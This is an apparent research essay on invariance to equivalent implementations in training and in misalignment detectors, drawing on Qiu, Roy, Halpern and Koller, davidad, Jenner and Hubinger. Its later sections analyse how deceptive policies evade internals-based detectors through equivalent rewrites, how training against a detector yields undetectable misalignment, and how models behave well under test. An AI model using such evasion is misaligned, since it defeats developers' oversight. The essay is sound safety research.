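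If the set of interventions is large enough, no two implementations are equivalent. In the example, setting the first weight to 1 makes the network output b × x, which determines b and, since ab = 1, also a, so no two settings of the weights are equivalent. A rule that equivalent implementations must have equal probability would then not restrict training, because it would never apply to two different implementations.

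## Should a learning method be required to treat equivalent policies alike?

The argument for equal treatment starts from the fact that a policy affects the world only through its behaviour. Qiu and colleagues say that a neural network's weights have no meaning apart from the function they compute. If two settings of the weights compute the same function, and nobody will change them later, there seems to be no reason to prefer one over the other.

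Another, more technical argument is that if a method ranks weights instead of functions, its choice can depend on an arbitrary decision about how to parameterize the weights.

### The most likely weights and the most likely function

Training with weight decay is equivalent to giving the weights a normal prior and looking for the setting with the highest posterior density. Qiu and colleagues show that a change of coordinates can move this peak to any setting.

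Suppose a network has one weight, θ, and we want the method to choose the value c. We can describe the weight by u = (θ − c)³ instead. Values of θ within 0.1 of c become values of u within 0.001 of zero, so the same probability occupies a range 100 times shorter and its average density is 100 times higher. Within 0.01 of c, the average density is 10,000 times higher. The density at c itself is infinite, so the method chooses c whatever the data are, unless they rule it out completely. The model still contains the same functions with the same probabilities.

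A less contrived change is to describe each weight by its reciprocal, 1/θ. A standard normal prior peaks at θ = 0, but the same prior written as a density over 1/θ peaks where θ = ±√2. Qiu and colleagues tried this with a model that adds up bell-shaped curves. After the change, the method used more of the curves and learned a less smooth function from the same data.

Their alternative is to look for the function with the highest density. They maximise

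log p(D | f_θ) + log p(θ) − ½ log det J(θ),

where D is the data and f_θ is the function that the weights θ compute. The first term rewards a good fit, and the second is the log of the prior density of the weights. The third corrects for how much the function changes when the weights change. For a network with one output, each entry of the matrix J is the product of the output's derivatives with respect to two weights, averaged over inputs. The square root of its determinant is the factor by which a small volume of weights stretches when we map it to functions. More stretching spreads the same probability over more functions, which lowers the density.

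For example, let the output be e^θ·x, where θ has a standard normal prior and x² averages 1. Before any data arrive, the most likely weight is θ = 0, so the usual method gives the output x. The derivative of the output with respect to θ is e^θ·x, so J is e^(2θ) and the third term is −θ. The function-space objective is therefore −θ²/2 − θ plus a constant, which is highest at θ = −1, where the output is about 0.37x. If we instead describe the network by its slope s = e^θ, the density of s is highest at about 0.37, so the usual method now gives 0.37x. J is now 1, so the third term is zero and the function-space method still gives 0.37x.

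Qiu and colleagues tested the function-space method on functions made of 200 waves, with data drawn from the prior that the method assumed. It had lower error on new inputs than the usual method across a wide range of sample sizes, and it fitted less of the noise. But when they set the assumed noise in both methods to ten times its true level, the function-space method fitted the data badly, while the usual method remained fairly stable.

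The function-space method also requires choosing which inputs to average J over. In the wave experiment, the test inputs came from the range −1 to 1, and averaging only over inputs between −0.1 and 0.1 gave worse results than averaging over the whole range. Unlike the choice between θ and 1/θ, this choice has a clear meaning, since it specifies where the function's behaviour matters.

### Choosing a peak and drawing a sample

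The argument about coordinates applies to methods that choose the point of highest density. It does not apply to drawing a policy at random from the posterior or to taking a Bayesian average of all the networks' predictions, because a change of coordinates does not change the probability of any behaviour.

The argument about coordinates also does not address equivalent policies, so it does not support requirement A, that all implementations of a behaviour have equal probability or density. Kristiadi and colleagues distinguish a change of coordinates, which relabels every network, from a symmetry, which connects two different settings in the same weight space. A method could choose the same function in all coordinates and still return insertion sort twice as often as merge sort.

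In *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024) call it a "fundamental flaw" that approximate Bayesian methods give different densities to identical functions. Their main example is the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a bell-shaped distribution centred on a trained network. The bell is wide in directions where a small change to the weights does not affect the predictions on the training data.

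In the network that outputs w2·w1·x, for example, the settings equivalent to (1, 1) lie on a hyperbola. The bell-shaped distribution around (1, 1) extends along the straight line that touches the hyperbola at that point. This line passes through (2, 0), where the network always outputs 0. The setting with w1 = 2 that is equivalent to (1, 1) is (2, ½). Many networks drawn from the distribution therefore fit the data badly. On handwritten digits, predictions from such draws were only 14.6% accurate.

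Roy and colleagues replaced the single draw with many small random steps. At each step they recompute which directions change the predictions on the training data, and move only in those. The same digit classifier then reached 98.7% accuracy. On a set of small photographs, accuracy rose from 71.7% to 90.5%. An existing method, which treats the output as a linear function of the weights, scored 92.6% on the digits and 86.3% on the photographs.

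These large improvements are not evidence for A, because the bad predictions came from networks like (2, 0), which are not equivalent to the trained one. Exact Bayesian learning can also give equivalent settings different densities, and this does no harm because they fit equally well.

The results are more relevant to requirement C, that further training from equivalent networks should lead to the same distribution over behaviours. The shape of the bell depends on which of several equivalent networks the optimiser happened to find, so the same approximation can make different predictions after two training runs that ended with the same function.

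### One good policy is enough

In a comment on davidad's post, Jenner called equal probability for equivalent policies unnecessary because one good policy is enough. Jenner saw no reason to avoid restrictions on a policy's internals if they make a good policy easier to find.

Suppose a search draws uniformly from a million programs, of which 1,000 behave well, so it succeeds with probability 1/1,000. If we restrict the search to 10,000 programs with a certain structure, and 100 of these behave well, the probability of success rises to 1/100. The other 900 good programs now have probability zero, so A fails if any of them is equivalent to one of the 100. But the search needs to find only one good program, and it is now ten times as likely to do so.

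We could restore A by replacing the program we find with a random equivalent one. This would not change the distribution over behaviours, since A alone never affects it. But it could destroy whatever made the restricted form useful, such as being easy to read or check.

Davidad's post itself recommends looking for provable guarantees of good performance, for instance by model checking, in which a program examines every state that a system can reach. Some correct policies are much harder to prove correct than others, so a procedure that returns a policy only if it finds a proof within a day will accept some implementations and reject others that behave identically. This violates A, but it is a sensible precaution.

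Jenner's argument also counts against requirement B, that a behaviour's total probability should not depend on how many implementations it has. In the example, the restriction helps by removing a larger share of the bad programs than of the good ones. Under B, removing programs would not change any behaviour's probability unless it removed every implementation of some behaviour.

The objection assumes that the restriction favours good policies. A restriction to small networks, for example, might exclude every good policy and keep many that only look good in training. Testing this assumption requires comparing the total probabilities of good and bad behaviours before and after the restriction. That comparison doesn't depend on whether equivalent implementations have equal probability.

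### Infinite density in function space

Qiu and colleagues also found a serious problem with their function-space objective. Most networks have hidden neurons that can swap places without changing the output, and these symmetries create points of infinite density.

Suppose a network has two hidden neurons with weights a and b. Each multiplies x by its weight and outputs the result plus its square, and the network adds the two outputs:

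(a + b)x + (a² + b²)x².

Swapping a and b doesn't change the function. If both are 1, raising a to 1.01 and lowering b to 0.99 barely changes it, since a + b is still 2 and a² + b² only rises from 2 to 2.0002. In this network, the factor by which the map from weights to functions stretches area is proportional to the difference between a and b. For the same prior density of the weights, the density of the function is therefore 100 times higher when a and b differ by 0.01 than when they differ by 1, and it is infinite when they are equal.

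The method would then choose a network with two identical neurons, however badly it fitted the data. Qiu and colleagues prove that such points exist whenever a symmetry of the network leaves some setting of the weights unchanged, as swapping two identical neurons does. Rescaling the neurons of a ReLU network does not cause this problem, because at every setting of the weights it creates directions in which the function stays the same, and the calculation can leave those directions out.

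As with the change of coordinates, the problem comes from choosing the point of highest density. If a and b are independent standard normal variables, they differ by less than 0.01 only about 0.6% of the time, so a random draw would rarely land near these points, even though the density there is infinite.

Adding a small constant to each diagonal entry of J removes the infinities, but computing the determinant is still slow because the time it takes grows with the square of the number of weights. Qiu and colleagues therefore developed an approximation that adds random noise to the weights and penalises the resulting change in the outputs. For a network with a million weights and ten outputs, this reduces the extra computation by a factor of about ten million, ignoring constant factors.

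The approximation had lower error than standard training on seven of eight regression datasets. On a white wine dataset, for example, the error fell from 0.758 to 0.714. In image classification, the approximation made little difference to accuracy. A large pretrained network fine-tuned on photographs reached 96.4% accuracy with it and 96.3% without it, although the network's confidence matched its accuracy somewhat better with the approximation.

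These results provide little evidence about the value of invariance, because the approximation is not invariant. In the network that outputs a × b × x, the settings (a, b) = (10, 0.1) and (1, 1) are equivalent, but small noise in the weights changes the output more at (10, 0.1), so the approximation penalises that setting about 50 times as much.

Qiu and colleagues question whether the lack of invariance matters much in practice. Researchers don't switch from θ to 1/θ halfway through a project, and they developed today's networks and training methods together, using the standard coordinates. Although those coordinates are mathematically arbitrary, they reflect long experience of what works.

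### Why some dependence on representation is hard to avoid

Halpern and Koller, in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, studied how far a method of reasoning can be independent of how someone describes a problem. The methods they consider start from known facts and probabilities and draw conclusions about other probabilities.

In the paper's main example, we know nothing about an object and want the probability that it is colourful. One popular method, maximum entropy, chooses the most even distribution that fits what we know. If our only word is "colourful", maximum entropy gives 1/2. If we instead have the words "red", "blue" and "green", "colourful" means that at least one of them applies. Each word can apply or not, which gives eight combinations, and the object is colourful in seven of them, so the probability becomes 7/8.

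Methods other than maximum entropy have this problem too. Suppose a method gives "colourful" some probability α, strictly between 0 and 1, and its answers never depend on how the problem is described. It must then also give "red" the probability α, since we could have set up the problem with "red" in place of "colourful". The same goes for "blue" and "green". If an object can have at most one of these colours, the probability that it has one of the three is 3α. But "colourful" means having one of these three colours, so that probability should also be α. The two values can't be equal, because α is greater than 0.

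Halpern and Koller prove more generally that a fully representation-independent method, given only facts that are certain, can conclude almost nothing beyond what follows from them by logic. At most, it can add that a statement those facts leave open has a probability strictly between 0 and 1. They also prove that no such method can assume by default that unrelated facts are independent.

A learner has to go beyond logic, because its training data do not logically determine the right output for a new input. The theorem applies to training only by analogy. If it applied directly, no invariant method could generalise. It requires the same answers under every translation that preserves logical relations, including one that replaces "colourful" with "red". Requirements A and B are much weaker, because they apply only to implementations of the same behaviour and do not require different behaviours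 to be interchangeable.

The theorem therefore does not rule out a prior placed directly on functions. In the AND network, giving each behaviour a definite probability of ½ and dividing it equally among that behaviour's implementations met both A and B. Halpern and Koller note that once a Bayesian has chosen a prior, two descriptions of the same evidence always have the same effect. The difficulty is choosing a prior when one claims to know nothing.

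Their result does help explain a drawback of B. A learner must favour some behaviours over others, and in ordinary training many of these preferences seem to arise because some functions are computed by a larger volume of weights than others. B would remove that source, so the designer would have to supply another. Making all functions equally likely would not work, because such a learner never generalises.

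### Invariance under a limited set of changes

Halpern and Koller accept only some kinds of dependence on representation. They imagine two agents that have different sensors but have not yet observed anything. It would be odd if the agents disagreed about the distance to a tree only because one had a temperature sensor and the other a colour sensor.

Their compromise is to require invariance only under changes that seem reasonable. We might accept a change from "colourful" to "red, blue or green", but not one from "red" to "sparrow". The method has three steps:

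1. Choose the changes of description that should not matter.
2. Choose starting probabilities for each description so that they agree under those changes.
3. Update on the evidence in the usual way.

Halpern and Koller prove that the method is invariant under a change of representation if and only if the starting probabilities match before and after the change. Updating then preserves the match. For example, maximum entropy is invariant under any change that divides every possibility into the same number of smaller ones.

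In the AND network, adding a third weight to the AND made "copy x" less likely under a uniform draw. If we instead add a binary weight that has no effect on the output, each setting becomes two. "Copy x" then has two of the eight settings, so its probability stays at 1/4. A uniform draw therefore meets B when the added weight has no effect, but not when it joins the AND.

Limited invariance is often easy to achieve. With the usual random starting weights, SGD already treats reorderings of the same neurons alike, and Path-SGD is invariant to rescaling. Requiring invariance is reasonable when a change is only bookkeeping, such as renumbering neurons. The benefit of making training return insertion sort and merge sort equally often is less clear.

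### Putting the prior on functions

A Bayesian learner can fully meet B by assigning its prior probabilities to behaviours. It updates these probabilities on the data, draws a behaviour, and returns some implementation of it.

Suppose the AND network receives the input 1 with the label 1, and labels are wrong 10% of the time. The label has probability 0.9 under "copy x" and 0.1 under "always 0". If each behaviour started at ½, "copy x" now has probability 0.9. With a uniform prior on the weights, it started at 1/4 and now has

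(¼ × 0.9) / (¼ × 0.9 + ¾ × 0.1) = 0.75.

| Prior | Two weights in the AND | Three weights in the AND |
|---|---|---|
| ½ for each behaviour | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Uniform over the weights | 0.75 | 0.56 |

With a prior on functions, the result does not depend on the size of the network. But this example has only two behaviours, and nobody could list all the behaviours of a realistic network and assign a probability to each.

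One could start from a prior on the weights and, for each function, add up the probability of all the weights that compute it. Roy and colleagues call this impractical. Even if it were practical, it would not meet B, because each total would still depend on how many implementations the function has. The function-space objective of Qiu and colleagues also starts from a prior on the weights, so it fails to meet B for the same reason.

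A more practical approach is to place a prior on the function's values at a finite list of inputs, as David Wolpert suggested in 1993. But if the list is too short to determine the function, the prior cannot distinguish two policies that differ only on inputs outside the list, so a deceptive policy might count as the same as a good one.

### Natural gradient

Requirement C calls for a change to the update rule rather than the prior. The best-known candidate is natural gradient descent, which Shun-ichi Amari proposed in 1998. Ordinary gradient descent implicitly measures the size of a step by how far the weights move. Natural gradient measures it by how far the behaviour moves:

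new weights = old weights − η G⁻¹ ∇L,

where η is the step size, ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and the matrix G describes how strongly changes to the weights affect the behaviour. For models that output probabilities, G is usually the Fisher information. For the simple networks below, it is the same as J in the function-space objective.

With only one weight, the rule divides the gradient by the squared rate at which the output changes with the weight. Suppose a network outputs s·x, where x² averages 1, the loss is ½(s − 2)², and s starts at 4. We can train either s itself or its logarithm, θ. The gradient is 2 with respect to s and 8 with respect to θ. G is 1 for s and 16 for θ, so a natural gradient step changes s by −2η if we train s, or θ by −η/2 if we train θ. The table gives s after one step.

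| Step size η | Training s, either method | Training θ, ordinary gradient | Training θ, natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.001 | 2.426 |
| 0.1 | 3.8 | 1.797 | 3.805 |
| 0.01 | 3.98 | 3.692 | 3.98005 |

With natural gradient, the choice between s and θ matters less as the steps shrink. At a step size of 0.01, the two results differ by only 0.00005, compared with about 0.29 for ordinary gradient descent. *Accelerating Natural Gradient with Higher-Order Invariance* (2018) explains that a difference remains because the usual update is a straight-line approximation to a continuous path, and only the path is exactly invariant.

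The rule also has nearly the same effect on equivalent settings of one network. When the correct output of the network a × b × x was 2x, one ordinary step of size 0.1 led to 1.21x from (a, b) = (1, 1) but to about 11x from (10, 0.1). G has no inverse here, because changing a and b while keeping their product fixed does not affect the behaviour. The usual solution is to take the smallest weight change that has the desired effect on the output. One natural-gradient step then gives 1.1025x from (1, 1) and 1.100001x from (10, 0.1).

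Even with infinitely small steps, natural gradient does not always treat equivalent policies alike. The settings (1, 0) and (0, 0) both always output 0. Natural gradient increases b from (1, 0), and the output starts to improve, but it stays stuck at (0, 0), as ordinary gradient descent does.

Van Oostrum, Müller and Ay (2022), in *Invariance Properties of the Natural Gradient in Overparametrised Systems*, describe another exception. Suppose that as one weight varies, the network's behaviour traces a curve that crosses itself. At the crossing, two values of the weight give the same behaviour but lie on different branches of the curve. Natural gradient follows the current weight's branch, so training from these two equivalent settings leads to different behaviours.

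They also prove that no useful update rule can avoid all such dependence. The proof uses a cube, like the one that let us choose the most likely weight. If a network stores a weight w as v³, then at v = 0 the rate at which w changes is zero, however fast v changes. A rule that changed the behaviour at the same rate however the weights were stored would have to match this zero rate, so it could never change the behaviour.

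For large networks, G is also too big to use directly, since a million weights give it a trillion entries. Engineers use approximations instead, which can lose some of the invariance. Kristiadi and colleagues note that one popular approximation, K-FAC, is invariant only under a smaller class of coordinate changes. They also point out that, in the limit of small steps, any version of gradient descent becomes invariant to coordinates if one converts its measure of distance along with the weights. Invariance alone is therefore not a reason to prefer the Fisher information.

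Natural gradient approximates C but does not provide A or B. Where training ends among equivalent networks still depends on where it started, and a behaviour with more implementations still has more starting points.

C would be useful to people who test a policy's behaviour and then continue to train it. Two policies that behaved identically would respond to further training in the same way, so nobody would need to know how they worked inside to predict the result. But C would also remove the advantage of a well-organised implementation, which the evolved picture networks seemed to have in fine-tuning. If an update rule met C exactly, two networks that drew the same picture at every point would forget equally, even if one was better organised.

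## Detectors that inspect a policy's internals

Training can favour one of two equivalent policies without doing harm, but a detector that treats them differently may let a dangerous policy through. A search guided by such a detector could find the same deceptive behaviour in a form the detector misses. For this reason, davidad called respect for extensional equivalence a "bare-minimum kind of robustness" for any detector that a safety argument depends on.

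Suppose a network should copy its input, and all the training inputs lie between 0 and 10. Writing ρ(x) again for the larger of x and 0, the network computes

x − 5ρ(x − 10).

The network x − 5ρ(x − 10), where ρ(z) = max(0, z), copies every training input correctly but returns 2 for the input 12. A detector that flags any hidden neuron that stays at zero throughout training and has an outgoing weight larger than 1 in absolute value would flag this network, because its hidden neuron has an outgoing weight of −5. But the same function can be written as x − 0.5ρ(10x − 100), which the detector passes because the outgoing weight is only −0.5.

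The designer could respond by rescaling every neuron to a standard form before inspection. The search might then find ten copies of the original neuron, each with a weight of −0.5. If the detector merges identical neurons, the search could find copies that switch on at slightly different inputs, which would barely change the behaviour.

Rice's theorem implies that no detector for programs in general can always give a verdict, treat equivalent programs alike, and flag some programs but not others. A test that only runs a network on a list of inputs treats equivalent networks alike, but it can't find bad behaviour on other inputs.

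### Why separating equivalent policies breaks continuity

Davidad also put the point mathematically: a detector that separates equivalent policies cannot be continuous on any natural space of policies. Let d(π, σ) be the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies π and σ give to the same action after the same history. Let D(π) be the detector's score for π, from 0 for harmless to 1 for misaligned. The detector is continuous at π if, for every margin ε above 0, there is a distance δ above 0 such that

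d(π, σ) < δ implies |D(π) − D(σ)| < ε.

Suppose π and σ are equivalent, but the detector gives π a score of 1 and σ a score of 0. Equivalent policies give the same probabilities after every history, so d(π, σ) is 0, which is below any positive δ. But the scores differ by 1, so no δ works when ε is ½, and the detector is not continuous. The same argument covers any smaller nonzero gap between the scores if we choose ε below that gap.

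Lipschitz continuity is a stricter condition that limits the difference between two scores to a constant times d(π, σ). Equivalent policies have d(π, σ) = 0, so their scores must be equal.

The proof works for any distance that is zero between equivalent policies, but not for distances between weights. In the network that outputs a × b × x, the output of a detector that measures the size of the weight a changes smoothly with the weights, but it is 1 at (a, b) = (1, 1) and 10 at the equivalent (10, 0.1). By using the word "natural", Davidad thus assumes that the distance between two policies should reflect their behaviour. This is reasonable for a safety test, because the harm a policy does depends on its behaviour.

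A detector that outputs only yes or no cannot vary continuously with the policy if it passes a good policy and flags a bad one. We can turn the good policy into the bad one gradually, by following the bad one with probability t at each step and raising t from 0 to 1. The detector's output must jump at some value of t, even if it is always the same for equivalent policies. A continuous score avoids the jump, but someone still has to decide which scores are acceptable.

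### Using internals without depending on them

Davidad described two uses of a policy's internals that respect extensional equivalence. One is to use them only to speed up a calculation whose result depends on behaviour alone. Davidad's example was backpropagation, the standard method for computing derivatives in a network.

Backpropagation calculates how strongly the output responds to each input by working backwards through the layers and multiplying their effects. It takes about as much computation as a few runs of the network, whereas changing one input at a time and rerunning the network would take a million extra runs for a million inputs. For the network that outputs a × b × x, backpropagation multiplies 1 by 1 when (a, b) is (1, 1) and 10 by 0.1 when (a, b) is (10, 0.1), and gets 1 both times.

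This holds for derivatives with respect to the inputs. Derivatives with respect to the weights depend on the implementation, which is why gradient descent can treat equivalent networks differently. *A mathematical model for automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2020) explains another exception, at points where a function has a corner. For example, ρ(x) and x + ρ(−x) are the same function. Software usually takes the derivative of ρ at 0 to be 0, so at x = 0 it returns a derivative of 0 for the first formula and 1 for the second.

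Internals can also shorten proofs about behaviour. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to return the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 17 million possible inputs, and running a network on all of them proves exactly how accurate it is. The average was 99.92%. Inside, the networks pay about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next number down, and then copy what they attend to. Proofs that use this structure need far less computation but guarantee less:

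| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | About 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check the network's main parts separately | About 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | About 2²¹ | 70.2% |

Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the proof assumes the worst case, so a poor explanation weakens the guarantee but can't make it false. But worst-case errors from different parts of a network add up. In some versions of the proof, the guaranteed accuracy fell to about 0.0003%.

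These shorter proofs don't quite meet davidad's condition, since two equivalent networks could receive different guarantees. But neither guarantee can exceed the networks' shared true accuracy, so rewriting a bad network can't give it a good guarantee. This suggests that a safety argument only needs a detector that rejects every implementation of a bad policy, even if it accepts one implementation of a good policy and rejects another.

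The other use davidad allowed is searching for possible explanations of a policy's behaviour that involve misalignment, without favouring those that resemble the actual network. Davidad gave no procedure for this. One version would compare the shortest program that produces the behaviour by pursuing a harmful goal with the shortest program that produces it in any other way. Equivalent policies would get the same result, because the comparison doesn't use their weights.

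Every behaviour has some misaligned explanation, so finding one would not be enough. For example, a program that sorts lists could do so because it wants to make paperclips and has concluded that sorting is always the best way to be left running. Comparing lengths is meant to rule out such contrived explanations. However, no algorithm can find the shortest program for every behaviour, so in practice the search would have to be approximate. It would also need complete information about the behaviour, including in untested situations.

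### Guarantees about behaviour

Davidad preferred to prove directly that a policy does well on the scoring function J. One way is to bound the policy's regret, max J − J(π), which is the difference between the highest possible score and its own. If every policy within 0.05 of the maximum is safe, proving that a policy's regret is at most 0.03 is enough to show that it is safe. Model checking is another option. Since J depends only on behaviour, a bound proved for one policy also holds for all policies that behave identically, even if it would have been harder to prove for them.

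Davidad expected AI to help find such proofs through Las Vegas algorithms, which may take an unpredictable amount of time but never return a wrong answer. A neural network can suggest where to look for a proof, and bad suggestions only waste time. Monte Carlo algorithms, by contrast, finish on schedule but sometimes return a wrong answer.

A proof about J requires a precise definition of J, which requires a formal model of the world. Davidad thought a neural network could supply this model if it only made predictions and was separate from the policy. People would then have to work out which parts of the network's internal state stand for the things they care about. Davidad was unusually optimistic about making such world models interpretable and unusually pessimistic about doing the same for policies.

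Treating equivalent policies equally does not answer Turner's objection that some policies would probably exploit errors in J. Suppose J measures injuries by counting calls for an ambulance. A policy that cuts the telephone lines gets a good score, and so does every equivalent policy. Davidad classed such weaknesses as failures of outer alignment, and said that to avoid them people would have to find concepts, defined within a formal world model, that reliably pick out at least the worst outcomes. This answer correctly classifies the problem as one of outer alignment under davidad's scheme, but does not solve it.

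Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues developed the approach into a general framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A system counts as "guaranteed safe" if a verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that it meets a safety specification, relative to a world model. They argue that testing alone cannot give comparable assurance. For instance, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its precautions within a day of release. Deceptive policies are especially hard to rule out by testing because they may recognise features that occur only in tests.

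The world model is the hardest part to supply. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety as a priority but describes sound abstractions of physical laws as still challenging to construct. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) reports that researchers have learned world models with measurable error and have used learned models to improve policies with safety guarantees. It still presents agents that learn fully verifiable world models as a goal for the next generation of systems.

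Davidad went on to direct Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British research funder ARIA, which began in 2024. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical safety guarantees, and so build support for deploying powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad explained that the programme had cancelled its machine-learning track because general AI models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have many of the abilities the track was meant to develop.

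Nora Ammann, who has since become programme director, reports in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) that the £18 million for that track went to software tools for formal modelling and proof. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It is due to end in late 2027. Davidad's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

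The American defence project HACMS is a precedent for this. Its verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a manned helicopter. But a proof about a firewall that an AI system wrote shows nothing about how that system will behave in other situations. The programme has therefore moved away from the problem davidad discussed in 2022, although it still covers neural networks that control physical equipment.

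For those networks, Ammann favours "neural certificates", which are hard to find but much easier to check. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls at every step until the system reaches a stable state. If a controller halves its error x at each step, x² falls to a quarter of its previous value, which proves that the error shrinks towards zero. A certificate of this kind describes what the controller does to the system, so it is also valid for any equivalent controller.

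### When an imperfect detector is enough

Jenner agreed with davidad that a perfect detector must respect extensional equivalence, but doubted that safety requires a perfect one. A detector could still push training away from simple deceptive policies. That would be enough if the simplest remaining policy was not deceptive, even if a complicated policy that behaves identically to a rejected one could still pass.

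Suppose training favours short programs, so that each extra bit halves a program's probability. The shortest deceptive policy takes 100 bits, the shortest good one takes 110, and the shortest deceptive one that evades the detector takes 125. Without the detector, the 100-bit deceptive policy is about 1,000 times as likely as the good one. If training discards whatever the detector flags, the good policy is about 33,000 times as likely as the 125-bit deceptive one. This advantage would disappear if there were about 33,000 evasive deceptive policies of that length.

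Jenner found it plausible that the policies in an equivalence class are either similar in structure or too complex for training to find. The network that misbehaves above 10 is a counterexample for a crude detector, since rescaling one neuron hides the problem from the detector without making the network more complex. A better detector would ignore rescaling. Jenner's conjecture is more plausible for detectors that respond to the algorithm a network carries out, but nobody has established it for large networks.

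What matters for this argument is how often the detector catches the bad policies that training actually produces. Let T(w) be the probability that training returns the implementation w, and let D(w) now be 1 if the detector flags w and 0 if it does not. The detection rate is

Σ T(w)D(w) / Σ T(w),

where both sums run over all implementations of bad behaviours. It is an average weighted by T, so forms that training never produces have no effect on it. But the rate can change if training starts to produce different implementations of the same behaviours.

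For example, suppose the only bad behaviour has two implementations, one that the detector flags and one that it misses. Training returns the first with probability 9% and the second with probability 1%, so the detector catches 90% of bad policies. The other 90% of policies are good, and the detector wrongly flags 5% of them. Out of 1,000 policies, 10 bad ones and 855 good ones pass, so 1.2% of those that pass are bad.

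Now suppose selection changes the two probabilities to 2% and 8%. Training produces the bad behaviour as often as before, but the detection rate is only 20%. 80 bad policies pass, along with the same 855 good ones, so the share of bad policies among those that pass rises to 8.6%.

| Detection rate | Bad policies that pass, out of 100 | Good policies that pass, out of 900 | Share of passing policies that are bad |
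|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 855 | 1.2% |
| 50% | 50 | 855 | 5.5% |
| 20% | 80 | 855 | 8.6% |
| 5% | 95 | 855 | 10% |

At a detection rate of 5%, the detector flags good and bad policies equally often, so it is useless. If the detector classified equivalent policies the same way, moving probability between the two implementations could not affect the detection rate. Requirement A, that all implementations of a behaviour have equal probability, would also prevent such a shift, but it would fix the rate at 50% in this example, which is worse than the original 90%.

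### Checking once or training against the detector

A detector that only checks finished policies does not shift the probabilities in this way. If a policy fails, the developer can discard it and train another by the same procedure. Each new policy comes from the same distribution, so the detection rate stays at 90%, and the first policy to pass has a 1.2% chance of being bad.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025) makes this case with a less favourable example. Only 10% of the available training ideas produce an aligned model. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, but every misaligned model that fails is very close in weight space to one that passes. Training one model after another until one passes gives an aligned model half the time, because aligned models that pass (10% × 90%) are as common as misaligned models that pass (90%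 × 10%). If training instead penalises models that fail, it will probably turn detectable misalignment into undetectable misalignment, and the chance of an aligned model will stay at about 10%.

The post compares this to looking for someone who speaks French. Alice asks passers-by to translate "I want a million pounds", and the first to succeed probably speaks French. Bob puts up a poster offering a million pounds to the first person to say the phrase in French. Someone who doesn't speak the language sees the poster, looks up the translation and takes the money.

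Experiments with AI models have produced shifts of this kind, in which training against a detector led to misbehaviour that it no longer caught.

The distinction is less sharp in practice. After a failure, developers use the result to decide which training method to try next. Over many attempts, this too selects for policies that the detector misses, though more slowly than gradient descent would. The attempts may also fail together. A commenter on the post noted that alignment may be so easy that most ideas work, or so hard that almost none do. Repeated testing helps most when some ideas work and others don't.

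*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, argues that training against a test can sometimes be the better choice. It starts from Bayes' rule:

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before the test × (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models).

In the post's example, the odds that a model is aligned are 1 to 9 before the test. Aligned models pass 9 times as often as misaligned ones, so the odds are even for a model that passes. Suppose training against the test makes both kinds of model equally likely to pass, so the test becomes worthless, but also raises the odds before the test to 3 to 1. A model that passes then has a 75% probability of being aligned, instead of 50%. According to the reply, this could happen if the test shapes a model's values early in training, before the model can fool it.

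The formula is correct, but whether training improves the odds enough is an empirical question. In this example, the odds must rise more than ninefold to make up for losing the test. Training against a detector also makes its later results less informative, so developers would need another way to find out whether the odds had risen.

### Specifying the mechanism

On AXRP, Hubinger gave a more general reason to inspect a policy's internals, using the example of a model trained on small mazes with a green arrow at the exit. The model could learn to aim for the exit or for the arrow. In a larger maze with the arrow somewhere in the middle, one kind of model goes to the exit and the other to the arrow. The two are not extensionally equivalent, but a developer who has only the small mazes can't tell them apart by their behaviour.

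Hubinger concludes that developers need to reason about how a model works, because the outcome depends on the inductive biases of training. For the same reason, *Risks from Learned Optimization* defines an optimiser by its mechanism, as a system that searches through possible plans or actions according to some objective. A purely behavioural definition would make it harder to judge how likely training is to produce an optimiser.

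*A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (Hubinger, 2022) applies this reasoning to detectors. Developers would choose a "training goal", a description of the kind of mechanism they want, and use interpretability tools to enforce it. Some of the tools Hubinger describes only need to work on models that ordinary training produces, as in Jenner's argument, but enforcing a goal requires tools that are "robust to training". If training penalises a model when such a tool finds that it cares about gold coins, the model must actually stop caring about them, not just appear to. Hubinger wrote that progress on such tools was "essentially nonexistent" at the time.

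Hubinger expects deception to be easier to prevent than to detect. Gradient descent changes a model in small steps that researchers might learn to follow, whereas a capable deceptive model could try to hide its reasoning. Hubinger therefore suggests looking for a precursor, something simpler that a model must have before it can become deceptive. One candidate is planning far ahead, since a model that never learns to do this may never become deceptive.

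Hubinger warns that this fails if there is another route to deception that avoids the precursor. Such a route always exists in principle, because any deceptive policy is extensionally equivalent, on inputs of limited length, to a large enough table of inputs and responses, which does no planning. Such a table would be far too large for training to produce, so the search for precursors can ignore it. But the search must cover every form of deception that training could realistically produce. Davidad's demand covers all implementations, so it doesn't require knowing which ones are realistic.

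In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023), Hubinger similarly proposes that evaluations test how well developers understand what kind of model they have trained and why, as well as the model's behaviour. Behavioural tests can measure what a model is able to do, because further training on a task should bring out abilities that it is hiding. They are much less reliable for alignment, since a deceptive model can behave well whenever it may be under test. Nobody yet knows how to measure developers' understanding. One possibility is to have them predict the model's behaviour on new tasks, but they could do that by training a similar model and watching it, without understanding either.

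Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that findings about a model's internals, even if correct, are unlikely to convince people to take action that requires sacrifice. Developers could still use such findings to study how to prevent misalignment and to look for situations in which the model openly misbehaves.
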